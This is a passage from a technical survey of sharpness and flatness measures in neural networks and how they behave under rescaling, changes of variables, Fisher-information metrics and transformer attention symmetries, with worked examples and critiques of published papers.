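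Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama take a different approach in *Normalized Flat Minima* (2019), based on how much random noise the weights can tolerate. Their method starts from PAC-Bayesian theory, which limits the error of a network with noisy weights. More noise raises the training loss, but it also lowers a penalty for specifying the weights precisely. For a layer with weights Wᵢⱼ and second derivatives Hᵢⱼ (one for each weight), the normalised sharpness is, up to constant factors, the smallest value of

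Σ (Hᵢⱼ σᵢ²τⱼ² + Wᵢⱼ² / (σᵢ²τⱼ²))

over all positive σᵢ and τⱼ. The noise on weight Wᵢⱼ has standard deviation σᵢτⱼ, with one factor for its row and one for its column. The measure for the network adds up the layers.

If rescaling multiplies row i by α, it divides the second derivatives there by α². Multiplying σᵢ by α then returns every term in the sum to its original value, so the sum's smallest value doesn't change. The same argument works for columns. In the two-weight network, the sum for the layer containing u is v²σ²τ² + u²/(σ²τ²). Its smallest value is 2uv, which is 2 at every minimum of the loss.

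Zhang and colleagues object that the invariant measures that Petzka, Rangamani, Tsuzuku and their colleagues proposed in 2019 handle only layer-wise scaling. This is true of Rangamani's measure, Petzka's main one, and a simpler version of normalised sharpness with one noise level per layer, which reduces to ‖W‖ times the square root of the trace. But the version with separate factors for rows and columns also handles scaling of single units. Kwon and colleagues point out that this method requires the weights to be at a point where the gradient is zero.

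### Relative flatness

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, connect the correction for scale to the features a network computes. They split the network at one layer. Everything before that layer turns an input into a vector h of m features, and the layer multiplies h by its weight matrix W. For any m-by-m matrix A,

W(h + Ah) = (W + WA)h.

Changing the features in proportion to their size therefore has the same effect as changing the weights in proportion to theirs. If the loss is flat under proportional changes to W, small proportional changes to the features increase the loss only slightly.

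Let w_s be row s of W, and let H_{s,s'} be the block of second derivatives for one weight in row s and one in row s'. Relative flatness is

κ = Σ (w_s·w_s') × trace(H_{s,s'}),

summed over all pairs of rows. Despite its name, it is larger at sharper minima. If A is a random rotation multiplied by a small number δ, the average rise in training loss at a minimum is δ²κ/(2m). In the two-weight network, splitting at the layer that contains v gives κ = v²u² = 1 at every minimum. For linear regression with squared error, κ is a constant times ‖w‖², the penalty used in ridge regression. *FAM* (2023) adds relative flatness to the training objective as a penalty.

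Rescaling a whole layer or most single units does not change κ. The exception is a unit whose output is a feature in h, because rescaling it changes only one column of W. Putting the features on a common scale before computing κ fixes this. The paper describes this as dividing by each feature's variance, but the divisor must be the standard deviation, since doubling a feature doubles its standard deviation but quadruples its variance.

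The argument that relative flatness limits the generalisation gap also assumes that the training examples represent the data well in feature space and that small changes to the features do not change the correct label. In a test on artificial data, the correlation between κ and the gap disappeared when labels changed over short distances. The general bound also shrinks very slowly with more data, in proportion to N^(−2/(4 + m)) for N examples and m features. With 84 features, this factor is 0.78 for 50,000 examples and 0.74 for 500,000.

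### An upper bound that loses the invariance

Some researchers use an upper bound on κ because it is easier to calculate than κ's exact value. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) shows that this bound can change even when κ and the network's predictions stay the same.

For the last layer of a softmax classifier and a single example with features h, the exact value is

κ = ‖h‖² × Σ p_k‖w_k − w̄‖²,

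where p_k is the predicted probability of class k, w_k is its row of weights, and w̄ is the average of the rows weighted by these probabilities. The common upper bound is

‖h‖² × ‖W‖² × (1 − Σ p_k²).

Adding the same vector to every row shifts all the logits by the same amount, so the probabilities do not change. The distances between the rows also stay the same, so κ does too, but ‖W‖² can become as large as we like.

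For example, a classifier with two classes, one feature h = 1, and weights 0 and log 2 (about 0.69) gives probabilities of ⅓ and ⅔. Here κ is 0.107 and the bound is 0.214. Adding 10 to both weights raises the bound to 95 without changing κ.

Subtracting the average row from every row before computing the bound gives the smallest value among all the equivalent choices. In this example, the bound falls to 0.107, equal to κ. With more classes, the bound can remain loose even after this subtraction. In transformers trained on modular addition, it was still more than 100 times κ. Opazo also proves that the common convention of fixing one class's row at zero doubles the bound on average over the choice of class.

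The effect is much smaller in networks after ordinary training. In five image classifiers, the unrepaired bound started 10–12% above the repaired one, and weight decay closed the gap. The danger is greater when a training method tries to reduce the bound. In 45 pairs of models with identical predictions, Opazo shifted one model's rows until its bound was 100 times as large, then took one training step on each model. After the step, the predictions differed in every pair when training used the unrepaired bound, but still matched, up to rounding, when it used the repaired one.

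Opazo's most striking number comes from a separate error in a published robustness guarantee that uses the same bound. The guarantee limits how much the loss on an example can rise when its input changes slightly. It leaves out the gradient term on the grounds that the network is at a minimum of the training loss. But only the average gradient is zero there, and individual examples may have nonzero gradients.

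The counterexample has three training examples, all with input 1. Two have label 1 and the third has label 0. The weights 0 and log 2 minimise the training loss because they predict label 1 with probability ⅔. Changing the input of an example with label 1 from 1 to 0.99 raises its loss by 0.00232, more than 210 times the guarantee's supposed maximum of 0.0000110. Repairing the shift would not fix the guarantee, because the gradient term would still be missing. Opazo gives a corrected guarantee that includes this term.

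### The scale of the outputs

All the measures above correct for rescalings that leave a network's outputs unchanged. But multiplying only the last layer of a classifier by 10 makes all the logits 10 times as large. The class with the largest logit stays the same, so accuracy does not change, but the predicted probabilities become more extreme and the training loss changes. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that adaptive sharpness also changes.

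The simplest case is a logistic loss with one weight, L(w) = log(1 + e⁻ʷ), for an example with input 1 and a positive label. The margin, which is how far the output lies on the correct side of zero, is w. The curvature is p(1 − p), where p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ) is the predicted probability of the correct label. Here, adaptive sharpness's corrected eigenvalue and relative flatness are both equal to w² times the curvature.

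| Margin w | Loss | Curvature | w² × curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0066 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 0.0045 |

All four classifiers make the same decision for every input, but the corrected curvature at a margin of 10 is about a hundredth of its value at a margin of 2. This is because, beyond a margin of about 2.4, the uncorrected curvature falls exponentially, faster than w² grows.

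The loss in this example has no minimum, because it keeps falling towards zero as w increases. The same is true of cross-entropy whenever a network classifies every training example correctly and we can multiply all its logits by a common factor, usually by enlarging the last layer. If there are two classes and example i has margin mᵢ > 0, multiplying the logits by a factor f changes its loss to log(1 + e^(−f·mᵢ)). This falls for every example as f grows, and approaches zero without reaching it. With more classes, each wrong class adds a similar exponential term, and the argument is the same. The loss on Opazo's three examples does have a minimum, because the same input appears with different labels and no network can classify all three correctly.

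The sharpness of such a network depends partly on when training stopped. Weight decay creates a finite minimum, but its position depends on the decay coefficient. Adding ½γw² to the logistic loss puts the minimum at w = 5.8 for γ = 0.0005 and at w = 7.2 for γ = 0.0001. The corrected sharpness, w² times the curvature of the logistic loss, is 0.099 at the first minimum and 0.038 at the second, so changing the weight decay alone changes it by a factor of 2.6.

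Whether it is a fault for sharpness to change with the scale of the outputs depends on the generalisation gap being studied. If the gap is a difference in loss, it also depends on that scale, so a measure that changes with the scale may be useful. If the gap is a difference in error rates, rescaling the outputs changes the sharpness but not the gap.

Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also measure sharpness after normalising the logits, a method they credit to Tsuzuku and colleagues. For each input, they divide the K logits by their standard deviation:

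f̃ᵢ = fᵢ / √((1/K) Σⱼ (fⱼ − f̄)²),

where f̄ is the average logit. They then compute the cross-entropy loss from the result. For example, the logits (3, 1, −1) have a standard deviation of 1.63, and normalising them gives (1.84, 0.61, −0.61). Multiplying the original logits by 10 multiplies the standard deviation by 10 as well, so the normalised logits stay the same. If the first class is correct, the ordinary loss falls from 0.14 to about 0.000000002 when we enlarge the logits, while the normalised loss is 0.32 in both cases.

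Normalised logits are bounded, so the normalised loss cannot approach zero. With ten classes, its lowest possible value is about 0.28, reached when the nine wrong classes have equal logits and the correct one has a larger logit. This makes networks with different training losses easier to compare. But training did not minimise the normalised loss, so its gradient at the trained weights may be far from zero, and the corrected eigenvalue may not determine the worst-case rise.

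## Can a sharpness measure be unaffected by every change of variables?

Adaptive sharpness is the same for every rescaled copy of a network, but it still depends on how we parameterise the weights. If we store the logarithm of a positive weight instead of the weight itself, the model and its loss stay the same but the curvature changes. A sharpness measure can avoid this if it includes its own definition of distance between models. But many definitions are possible, and the best-known one, the Fisher information, can give every minimum the same sharpness.

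### Two meanings of reparameterisation

Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, distinguish two operations that often share a name. A symmetry, such as rescaling, moves the weights to another point in the same space, where the same loss function has the same value. A change of variables describes the same model in new coordinates. If θ = g(η), the loss in terms of η is L̃(η) = L(g(η)), which is a different function on a different space.

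Symmetries connect only networks that compute the same function. A change of variables gives every model new coordinates, so it can change the relative sharpness of two models that compute different functions.

Authors sometimes write "reparameterisation-invariant" when they mean only that rescaling makes no difference. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) uses the term in this sense for relative flatness and for the Fisher–Rao norm, which combines the weights with the slopes of the network's output. For the two-weight network, whose output for input 1 is f = uv, the Fisher–Rao norm is

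(u ∂f/∂u + v ∂f/∂v)² = (2uv)².

This expression equals 4 at every minimum, however we rescale the weights. But if we write u = a³ and v = b³ and compute the same expression from a and b, we get (6a³b³)², which is 36 at every minimum.

### How the Hessian changes

For a single weight, differentiating L̃(η) = L(g(η)) twice gives

L̃″ = L″ × (g′)² + L′ × g″.

At a minimum L′ is zero, so the new curvature is the old one multiplied by (g′)².

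The loss ½(θ − 1)²(θ − 2)² has minima at θ = 1 and θ = 2, each with curvature 1. Substituting θ = g(η) = η³ multiplies the curvature at each minimum by g′(η)², where g′(η) = 3η². At θ = 1, g′ is 3 and the curvature becomes 9. At θ = 2, where η is about 1.26, g′ is about 4.76 and the curvature becomes about 22.7. The two minima were equally sharp in θ, but their sharpness differs by a factor of about 2.5 in η, and other changes of variables can rank them differently.

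| Stored variable η | Curvature at θ = 1 | Curvature at θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The weight, θ | 1 | 1 |
| Its cube root, so θ = η³ | 9 | 22.7 |
| Its logarithm, so θ = e^η | 1 | 4 |
| Its square, so θ = √η | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

For several weights, g′ becomes the Jacobian J, the table whose entry in row i and column j is ∂θᵢ/∂ηⱼ. A small step e in the new variables moves the old weights by Je. From a minimum, it therefore raises the loss by ½(Je)ᵀH(Je), so the new Hessian is

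H̃ = JᵀHJ.

This has the same form as the rule DHD for rescaling.

The two-weight network is an example. It computes the same functions as a model with one weight a and output ax, whose loss ½(a − 1)² has curvature H = 1. Writing a = uv gives J = (v, u). The matrix JᵀHJ then has rows (v², uv) and (uv, u²), which is the Hessian we found earlier on the valley floor. This map isn't one-to-one, because many pairs (u, v) give the same a, but the formula still holds.

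Away from a minimum, even the sign of the curvature can depend on the variables, because the new Hessian has an extra term, the sum over k of ∂L/∂θₖ times the matrix of second derivatives of θₖ with respect to the new variables. For example, the loss L = θ has no curvature, but substituting θ = η³ gives L = η³, whose curvature is 6 at η = 1 and −6 at η = −1.

### Changes of variables in practice

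Weight normalisation works much like polar coordinates. If we describe (u, v) by its length and angle, λ_max stays at 2 at (1, 1) but rises from 4.25 to 15.0 at (2, ½).

Kristiadi and colleagues trained a small regression network and rewrote it using weight normalisation. For both versions, they computed an approximate marginal likelihood, a score for comparing models that includes the determinant of the Hessian. The score fell from −212.7 to −227.1, although the part that measures fit to the data stayed at −143.4. Some of the difference arises because the rewritten network has more parameters.

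In another test, they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with SGD and with Adam. The trace of the Hessian was 1,532 for SGD and 1,930 for Adam, and the generalisation gaps were 5.2 and 7.2 percentage points, so the flatter network generalised better. When they rewrote the SGD network in variables half as large as its weights, its trace rose to 6,144 while its gap stayed the same. This objection is weaker than it seems, because they changed the variables of only one network. Halving the variables for both would have multiplied both traces by four and kept their order. The same change of variables, applied to every network, can change the order of their traces only if it stretches some parts of weight space more than others, as θ = η³ does.

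A less obvious example occurs in language models, where many normalisation layers come just before a weight matrix and end by multiplying each entry by a trainable number from a scale vector γ. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* that scale vectors in this position add nothing to what the model can compute, because the next matrix W could absorb them. In a model with about a billion weights, they account for only 80,640. Yet removing them from a model with 120 million weights raised its final loss by about 0.028, or 0.015 after retuning the learning rate.

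The choice of variables affects the path of training. If the effective weights p are a function of the stored variables q with Jacobian J, gradient flow on q moves p at the rate −JJᵀ∇L instead of −∇L. Wang and colleagues also tried storing γ as a magnitude and a direction, or as exponentials of other numbers, and both changes improved training. Engineers therefore have good reasons to change a model's variables, but the raw λ_max values of the resulting models may no longer be comparable.

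### A Hessian with its own ruler

Kristiadi and colleagues attribute the problem to a usually unstated assumption about how to measure the length of a step. We need such a measure to say how steep a direction is, and λ_max uses √(dᵀd) as the length of a step d in whatever variables we choose. Changing the variables therefore also changes which steps count as short.

A metric G makes the choice explicit. It is a positive-definite matrix at each point, and the squared length of a small step d is dᵀGd. The ordinary length corresponds to G = I. Sharpness at a minimum is then the largest value of

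dᵀHd / dᵀGd,

which equals the largest eigenvalue of G⁻¹H.

In new variables, a step e represents the old step Je. For it to have the same length as before, the metric has to become JᵀGJ. When J is invertible, the matrix G⁻¹H becomes

(JᵀGJ)⁻¹(JᵀHJ) = J⁻¹G⁻¹(Jᵀ)⁻¹JᵀHJ = J⁻¹(G⁻¹H)J.

If q is an eigenvector of G⁻¹H with eigenvalue λ, then J⁻¹q is an eigenvector of the new matrix with the same λ. All the eigenvalues therefore stay the same, and so do the trace and determinant. (One line of the paper's derivation prints G instead of G⁻¹, which must be a slip, because the line before it has the inverse.)

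In the example with minima at θ = 1 and θ = 2, let the metric G equal 1 in the variable θ. In the variable η, where θ = η³, the metric becomes (3η²)², which is 9 at the first minimum and about 22.7 at the second. Dividing each new curvature by the metric at that minimum gives 1 at both, as before. In polar coordinates, the same correction returns the two-weight network's value at (2, ½) from 15.0 to 4.25.

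The method also works away from a minimum if we subtract from the Hessian a term that depends on the gradient and on how G varies from point to point. For example, substituting θ = η³ turns the straight line L = θ into L = η³, which has second derivative 6η. The term is (2/η) × 3η² = 6η, so subtracting it removes the curvature that the change of variables introduced.

Standard software differentiates the loss correctly in the new variables but does not transform the metric. If we change variables and then compute λ_max in the usual way, we are in effect using a different metric G.

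### The metric remains a choice

The argument works for every G, so it gives no reason to prefer any particular one. Someone who regards η as the natural variable can set G = 1 there and get 9 and 22.7 for the two minima. Later changes of variables leave these values unchanged, as they do the values 1 and 1. *Flatness After All?* (2025) makes the same point, that curvature has no meaning until we specify how to measure angles and distances. Kristiadi and colleagues say they aim to keep existing measures consistent, not to find one that predicts generalisation better.

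They also compare optimisers, using G = I as the metric for SGD and Adam's step-size scaling as the metric for Adam, and find that Adam reaches much sharper minima. The result doesn't depend on the choice of variables, but it uses a different metric for each network, so some of the difference in sharpness may come from the metrics and not from the minima.

A fixed metric also fails to correct for symmetries, a problem Kristiadi and colleagues leave to future work. With G = I, the two-weight network has a sharpness of 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). The metric has to differ between the two points in a way that offsets this difference.

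Adaptive sharpness meets this requirement. Near a minimum, it corresponds to the metric with 1/wᵢ² on its diagonal, which gives a sharpness of 2 at both points. But the result changes if we change variables and recompute the metric from the new parameter values. For minima at θ = 1 and θ = 2, the corrected curvature θ²L″ is 1 and 4. Using log θ as the parameter and recomputing the metric gives 0 and 1.92.

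A metric that handles both problems automatically has to depend on what the network does and not on the numbers that describe it.

### The Fisher information

The Fisher information matrix F measures a step by how much it changes the network's predictions. For a network that gives a probability p(y|x) to each possible output y, F is the average of

(∇ log p(y|x)) (∇ log p(y|x))ᵀ

over the inputs x, with y drawn from the network's own predictions. For a small step d, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions is about ½dᵀFd. Rescaled copies of a network make the same predictions, and so does a network in new variables, so F changes in the required way in both cases.

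Unfortunately, F can be identical to the Hessian. Suppose the network has a single output f and we train it with half the squared error. This loss corresponds to predicting a normal distribution with mean f and variance 1, and F is then the average of ∇f∇fᵀ. The Hessian is the average of

∇f∇fᵀ + (f − y)∇²f,

where ∇²f is the matrix of second derivatives of f. If the network fits every training example exactly, f − y is zero and only ∇f∇fᵀ remains. So H = F if we compute both from the training inputs, and every nonzero eigenvalue of the ratio is 1.

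In the two-weight network, both matrices have rows (v², 1) and (1, u²) at a minimum, so the ratio's only nonzero eigenvalue is 1 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). These points represent the same network, so they should have the same sharpness. But the same argument gives 1 for any two networks that fit the training data exactly, even if one generalises much better than the other. If we measure the ball's radius ρ with F, the worst-case rise is about ½ρ² at every such minimum.

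With cross-entropy loss, H equals F if the logits are linear in the weights, as in logistic regression. In deeper networks, H has an additional term that depends on the second derivatives of the logits. As the fit improves, both F and this term shrink towards zero at similar rates, so H and F may still differ in relative terms.

Another difficulty is that F usually has no inverse in large networks. With K classes, each training example adds at most K − 1 independent directions to F, because the class probabilities must sum to 1. For 50,000 images in 10 classes, F covers at most 450,000 independent directions. A network with 16 million weights therefore has at least 15.5 million independent directions in which a step has zero length under F. Kristiadi and colleagues note that F is then not a valid metric.

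One remedy is the pseudo-inverse F†, which inverts F only in the directions where it is nonzero. In practice, the usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant c to every diagonal entry of F, but this makes the measure depend on the weights again. In the two-weight network, the damped ratio has the eigenvalue λ_max/(λ_max + c), which for c = 1 is 0.67 at (1, 1) and 0.99 at (10, 0.1). If c is much larger than λ_max, the eigenvalue is roughly λ_max/c, the raw sharpness divided by a constant.

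### A measure from individual gradients

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *A Reparametrization-Invariant Sharpness Measure Based on Information Geometry*, avoid dividing the Hessian by F. They use the gradients for individual examples, which need not be zero at a minimum. Their measure is

(1/N) Σ gᵢᵀF†gᵢ,

where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i. The pseudo-inverse leaves nothing out, because each gᵢ lies entirely in the directions where F is nonzero. They prove that the measure stays the same under changes of variables and under smooth symmetries.

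Jang and colleagues' measure resembles Takeuchi's information criterion, which estimates the generalisation gap in loss as trace(H⁻¹C)/N when there is a lot of data. Here C is the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ over the population of data. Jang and colleagues replace H with F and average over the training examples instead. This average shrinks as the network fits the training examples, because their gradients shrink. With squared error and an exact fit, every gᵢ is zero, so the measure is 0 at every such minimum and again does not distinguish between these minima.

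With cross-entropy, the measure does vary, but in a large enough network it depends only on how well the network fits the training data. To see this, suppose that changing the weights can move the logits of every training example independently. The term gᵢᵀF†gᵢ is the largest value of (gᵢ·d)²/(dᵀFd) over all steps d. With two classes, the best step changes only the output for example i, and the ratio becomes

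(1 − pᵢ)² / (pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/N) = N(1/pᵢ − 1),

where pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The whole measure is then

Σ (1/pᵢ − 1),

and the same formula holds for more classes. For 1,000 examples it is 111 if every pᵢ is 0.9, and 10.1 if every pᵢ is 0.99, whatever the shape of the loss around the weights. If the logits cannot all move independently, the measure is at most this sum.

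The experiments show a modest advantage. Jang and colleagues report how strongly several measures correlate with the generalisation gap on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

| Measure | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues | 0.660 | 0.610 |
| Trace of the Hessian | 0.608 | 0.544 |
| Petzka and colleagues | 0.570 | 0.555 |
| Rangamani and colleagues | 0.565 | 0.538 |
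| Fisher–Rao norm | 0.366 | 0.233 |

The plain trace has neither kind of invariance, but it did better than all three scale-corrected measures on MNIST and two of them on CIFAR-10, so invariance alone does not explain the ranking. Differences in training fit may explain some of the new measure's lead.

They also used an approximate version of the measure as a penalty during training. This gave higher test accuracy than SGD in all seven comparisons. Test accuracy was higher than with ASAM, which corrects only for scale, in four comparisons, lower in two and equal in one. The differences ranged from 0.63 percentage points higher to 0.46 lower, so the additional invariance brought no consistent gain over ASAM.

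### Fisher-geometric sharpness

Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, define sharpness directly from the ratio, as trace(F⁻¹H). For squared error at an exact fit, with F invertible and computed from the training inputs, this equals the number of weights. They use cross-entropy, and their theory assumes that F is invertible and that the training loss is zero. Cross-entropy is zero only if the model assigns probability 1 to the correct label of every training example. F is then zero on those examples, so the two assumptions are compatible only if F is computed from other inputs.

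The paper also offers a bound on the generalisation gap as evidence that flatter minima generalise better. But the sharpness measure is in the denominator of the published formula, so the bound gets smaller as sharpness increases, which is the opposite of the paper's conclusion.

In their experiments, they keep only the diagonal of F and add damping, and they acknowledge that the result is only approximately invariant. The table gives their averages for SGD with a learning rate of 0.01, together with the ratio of the two sharpness measures.

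| Data | Batch size | Fisher-based sharpness | Trace of the Hessian | Ratio | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 32 | 388 | 0.8 | 485 | 98.5 |
| MNIST | 128 | 12,285 | 24.6 | 499 | 98.1 |
| MNIST | 512 | 71,656 | 143.7 | 499 | 97.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 128,412 | 299.0 | 429 | 77.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 386,247 | 825.7 | 468 | 80.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | 802,797 | 1,658.8 | 484 | 76.6 |

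The Fisher-based measure is between about 430 and 500 times the plain trace in every row, although the trace varies by a factor of about 2,000. We would expect this if the damping constant were much larger than most entries of F, because the measure would then be little more than the trace divided by a constant. The experiments therefore give almost no support to the claim that the measure tracks generalisation better than the trace.

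Ahmed and colleagues compared SGD with Adam on CIFAR-10 at a batch size of 128, and the two measures ranked the optimisers in opposite orders. The Fisher-based measure was lower for Adam (226,738 against 386,247), while the trace was higher (1,158 against 826). Adam's test accuracy was slightly lower (79.4% against 80.3%), so in this comparison the uncorrected trace gave the expected order, with lower sharpness matching higher accuracy. When they trained with SGD on CIFAR-10 at four learning rates, the network with the lowest Fisher-based sharpness (95,287) also had the lowest accuracy (60.9%). They attribute this to unstable training at that learning rate.

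### Other metrics

*Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* measures a step by the change in the network's outputs on the training inputs, after removing the directions that symmetries create. To get a valid metric, it considers only points where every remaining direction changes some output. A network with far more weights than training outputs has no such points unless symmetries account for the excess. For squared error at an exact fit, this metric is also proportional to the Hessian, so it has the same problem as F.

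*Flatness After All?* measures a step d by how much it changes the loss on individual examples. The squared length of d is the average of (gᵢ·d)², where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i. If we took this average over training examples that the network fits exactly, every step would have length zero. Averaging over the whole population of data avoids this as long as the network still makes errors on new examples.

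Jacobsen and Arvanitidis (2025), in *Monge SAM*, use a metric that needs no probabilities and always has an inverse:

G = I + ggᵀ,

where g is the gradient of the loss. The squared length of a step is then ‖d‖² + (g·d)², which is the squared distance we would travel along the surface of the loss landscape, including the climb. SAM's uphill step keeps its direction under this metric but becomes shorter by a factor of √(1 + ‖g‖²). Where the gradient has length 3, for example, the step is about a third as long.

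The gradient g is zero at a minimum, so G = I and the corrected sharpness is the raw λ_max. Monge SAM therefore avoids the problem with the Fisher information, but it does not correct for rescaling. It is unaffected by a change of variables only if we also transform the identity matrix in G. If we instead recompute I + ggᵀ from η in the earlier example, the two minima again have curvatures of 9 and 22.7.

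Jacobsen and Arvanitidis illustrate Monge SAM with the loss (1 − θ₁θ₂)², which is twice that of the two-weight network. Monge SAM moves along the valley to the flattest points, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while ASAM stops at various places along it. They present this as a weakness of ASAM. But if θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights u and v, the network computes the same function everywhere on the valley floor, so moving along it cannot improve generalisation, and a scale-corrected method need not favour any of these points.

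In larger networks, the shorter uphill steps had mixed effects. Starting from a ResNet-18 that fitted its training images but had only 48% test accuracy, SAM with ρ = 0.05 quickly left the surrounding valley and improved substantially, while Monge SAM stayed in the valley and improved less. Monge SAM did better than SAM on CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in a shared space. Jacobsen and Arvanitidis measured the fraction of its eight nearest neighbours that an image shared with its caption, which was 0.351 before fine-tuning, 0.405 after SAM and 0.446 after Monge SAM. SAM had become unstable at the higher learning rates, so Monge SAM's advantage may come from its shorter steps. Neither experiment trained the same network in two sets of variables, so neither tests whether invariance itself helps.

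## Why do transformers need more than a correction for scale?

Adaptive sharpness does not change under any symmetry that multiplies individual weights by positive numbers. Transformers also have a symmetry that mixes weights with one another, and adaptive sharpness can change under it even where raw λ_max does not. *Hide & Seek* (da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025) proposed geodesic sharpness to remove that change. Geodesic sharpness correlates more strongly with the generalisation gap than adaptive sharpness does, but in two of the paper's three tests the sharper models generalised better.

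### The symmetry in attention

A transformer represents each token by a vector x of d numbers. An attention layer multiplies the vector of token i by a matrix W_q to get a query, and the vector of token j by a matrix W_k to get a key. The dot product of the query and the key is

xᵢ W_q W_kᵀ xⱼᵀ.

After scaling and a softmax, this number sets how much token j contributes to the new vector for token i. The contribution itself is xⱼW_vW_o, where W_v and W_o are two more weight matrices.

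The query and key weights affect the output only through the product W_qW_kᵀ. For any invertible matrix A, we can replace W_q by W_qA⁻¹ and W_k by W_kAᵀ. The new product is W_qA⁻¹AW_kᵀ = W_qW_kᵀ, so the layer gives the same output for every input. The product W_vW_o allows the same kind of change with a second invertible matrix.

Choosing A = αI gives the familiar rescaling, but A can also rotate or shear the queries and keys. Andriushchenko and colleagues considered only rescaling when they argued that adaptive sharpness has the invariances that vision transformers need.

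A layer with one attention head and four d by d matrices has 4d² weights. The two invertible matrices each have d² free entries, so 2d² dimensions of the weight space, half the total, don't affect the function.

Practical models split each attention layer into several heads with narrower queries and values, which reduces the redundancy. With h heads of width d/h, the redundancy comes from 2h matrices with (d/h)² entries each, so the redundant share falls from 1/2 to 1/(2h). Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, count over 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a model with 110 million weights, or about 1%. An attention layer with 12 heads of width 64 still has 98,304 redundant dimensions, far more than the 3,072 that rescaling produces in a ReLU layer with 3,072 hidden units.

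Wang and Wang also prove that the only other symmetry of standard attention is reordering the heads, provided the weight matrices have full column rank and meet a further technical condition. In GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion weights, the permitted transformations left the outputs unchanged to machine precision, while other transformations caused large errors.

Many recent language models have a smaller symmetry because they use rotary position encodings. These rotate pairs of coordinates in the queries and keys by angles that depend on the token's position. The matrix A must now give the same result whether we apply it before or after those rotations. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) prove in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that A can therefore only rotate and scale each pair. For a head of width 64, this leaves 64 free numbers for the queries and keys instead of 4,096.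 The values and outputs keep the full symmetry.

### A rotation that changes adaptive sharpness

The matrix version of the two-weight network shows the problem. Let U and V be 2-by-2 matrices with the loss

½‖UVᵀ − I‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The loss is zero at U = V = I. If we change U by P and V by Q, the loss rises to second order by

½‖P + Qᵀ‖² = Σ ½(Pᵢⱼ + Qⱼᵢ)².

Each term involves one weight from U and one from V. Its Hessian has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), as in the two-weight network at (1, 1). The full Hessian consists of four such blocks, each with eigenvalues 2 and 0, so raw λ_max is 2.

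Adaptive sharpness multiplies the Hessian on both sides by the absolute values of the weights. Because the diagonal weights are 1 and the others are 0, this leaves two of the four blocks unchanged and sets the other two to zero. The corrected eigenvalue is therefore also 2.

Now we rotate both matrices by 45 degrees, so U and V both become the matrix R with rows (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71). Their product UVᵀ = RRᵀ is still I. The second-order rise in loss is now ½‖PRᵀ + RQᵀ‖². Substituting P = P′R and Q = Q′R turns this back into ½‖P′ + Q′ᵀ‖². This substitution is a rotation, so it does not change the lengths of steps, and raw λ_max is still 2.

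All eight weights now have the same size, 1/√2. The adaptive correction multiplies every entry of the Hessian by 1/√2 × 1/√2 = ½, so the corrected eigenvalue falls to 1. The network computes the same function as before, but its adaptive sharpness has halved, so the correction breaks an invariance that the raw measure had.

Adaptive sharpness changes under rotation because it measures each weight against its own size, and a rotation redistributes size among the weights. For a rotation by any angle θ up to 45 degrees, the corrected eigenvalue is 2cos²θ. The zero weights at U = V = I, which cannot move under adaptive sharpness, are only part of the explanation, because the eigenvalue still depends on θ when no weight is zero. At 30 degrees, for instance, it is 1.5.

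Rotations leave raw λ_max unchanged because they preserve ordinary distance, but most invertible matrices do not preserve it. For example, the shear A with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) raises raw λ_max from 2 to 5.24 and the adaptive eigenvalue from 2 to 4.73. A measure that stays unchanged under the whole symmetry needs a different definition of distance.

### How geodesic sharpness works

Da Silva and colleagues treat all equivalent settings of the weights as a single point, as Rangamani and colleagues had done for layer-wise rescaling. In the two-weight network, each curve on which uv is constant becomes one point.

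To measure distances between these points, they need a metric that gives equivalent steps the same length. One choice, which we can call the inverse metric, defines the squared length of a step (P, Q) from (U, V) as

trace((UᵀU)⁻¹PᵀP) + trace((VᵀV)⁻¹QᵀQ).

If we replace U by UA⁻¹, the equivalent step is PA⁻¹. The first term then becomes trace(A(UᵀU)⁻¹PᵀPA⁻¹), where A and A⁻¹ cancel inside the trace, and the same happens in the second term. When U and V are single numbers u and v, the squared length is (P/u)² + (Q/v)², the same squared length that adaptive sharpness uses.

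At U = V = I, the inverse metric is the ordinary one, so the sharpness is 2. Every other minimum in the example is equivalent to this one, so it also has sharpness 2.

| Weights | Raw λ_max | Adaptive eigenvalue | Eigenvalue with the inverse metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| U = V = I | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Both rotated by 45° | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Sheared | 5.24 | 4.73 | 2 |

A second choice, the mixed metric, uses ‖PVᵀ‖² + ‖UQᵀ‖², the squared sizes of the changes that P and Q each make to the product UVᵀ. It has the same invariance and does not require inverting UᵀU.

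The metric also determines which directions to search. Some steps only move the weights to an equivalent setting, such as a step along (u, −v) in the two-weight network. Geodesic sharpness uses only steps that are perpendicular to all of these under the metric. In the two-weight network, the perpendicular steps change u and v by the same fraction.

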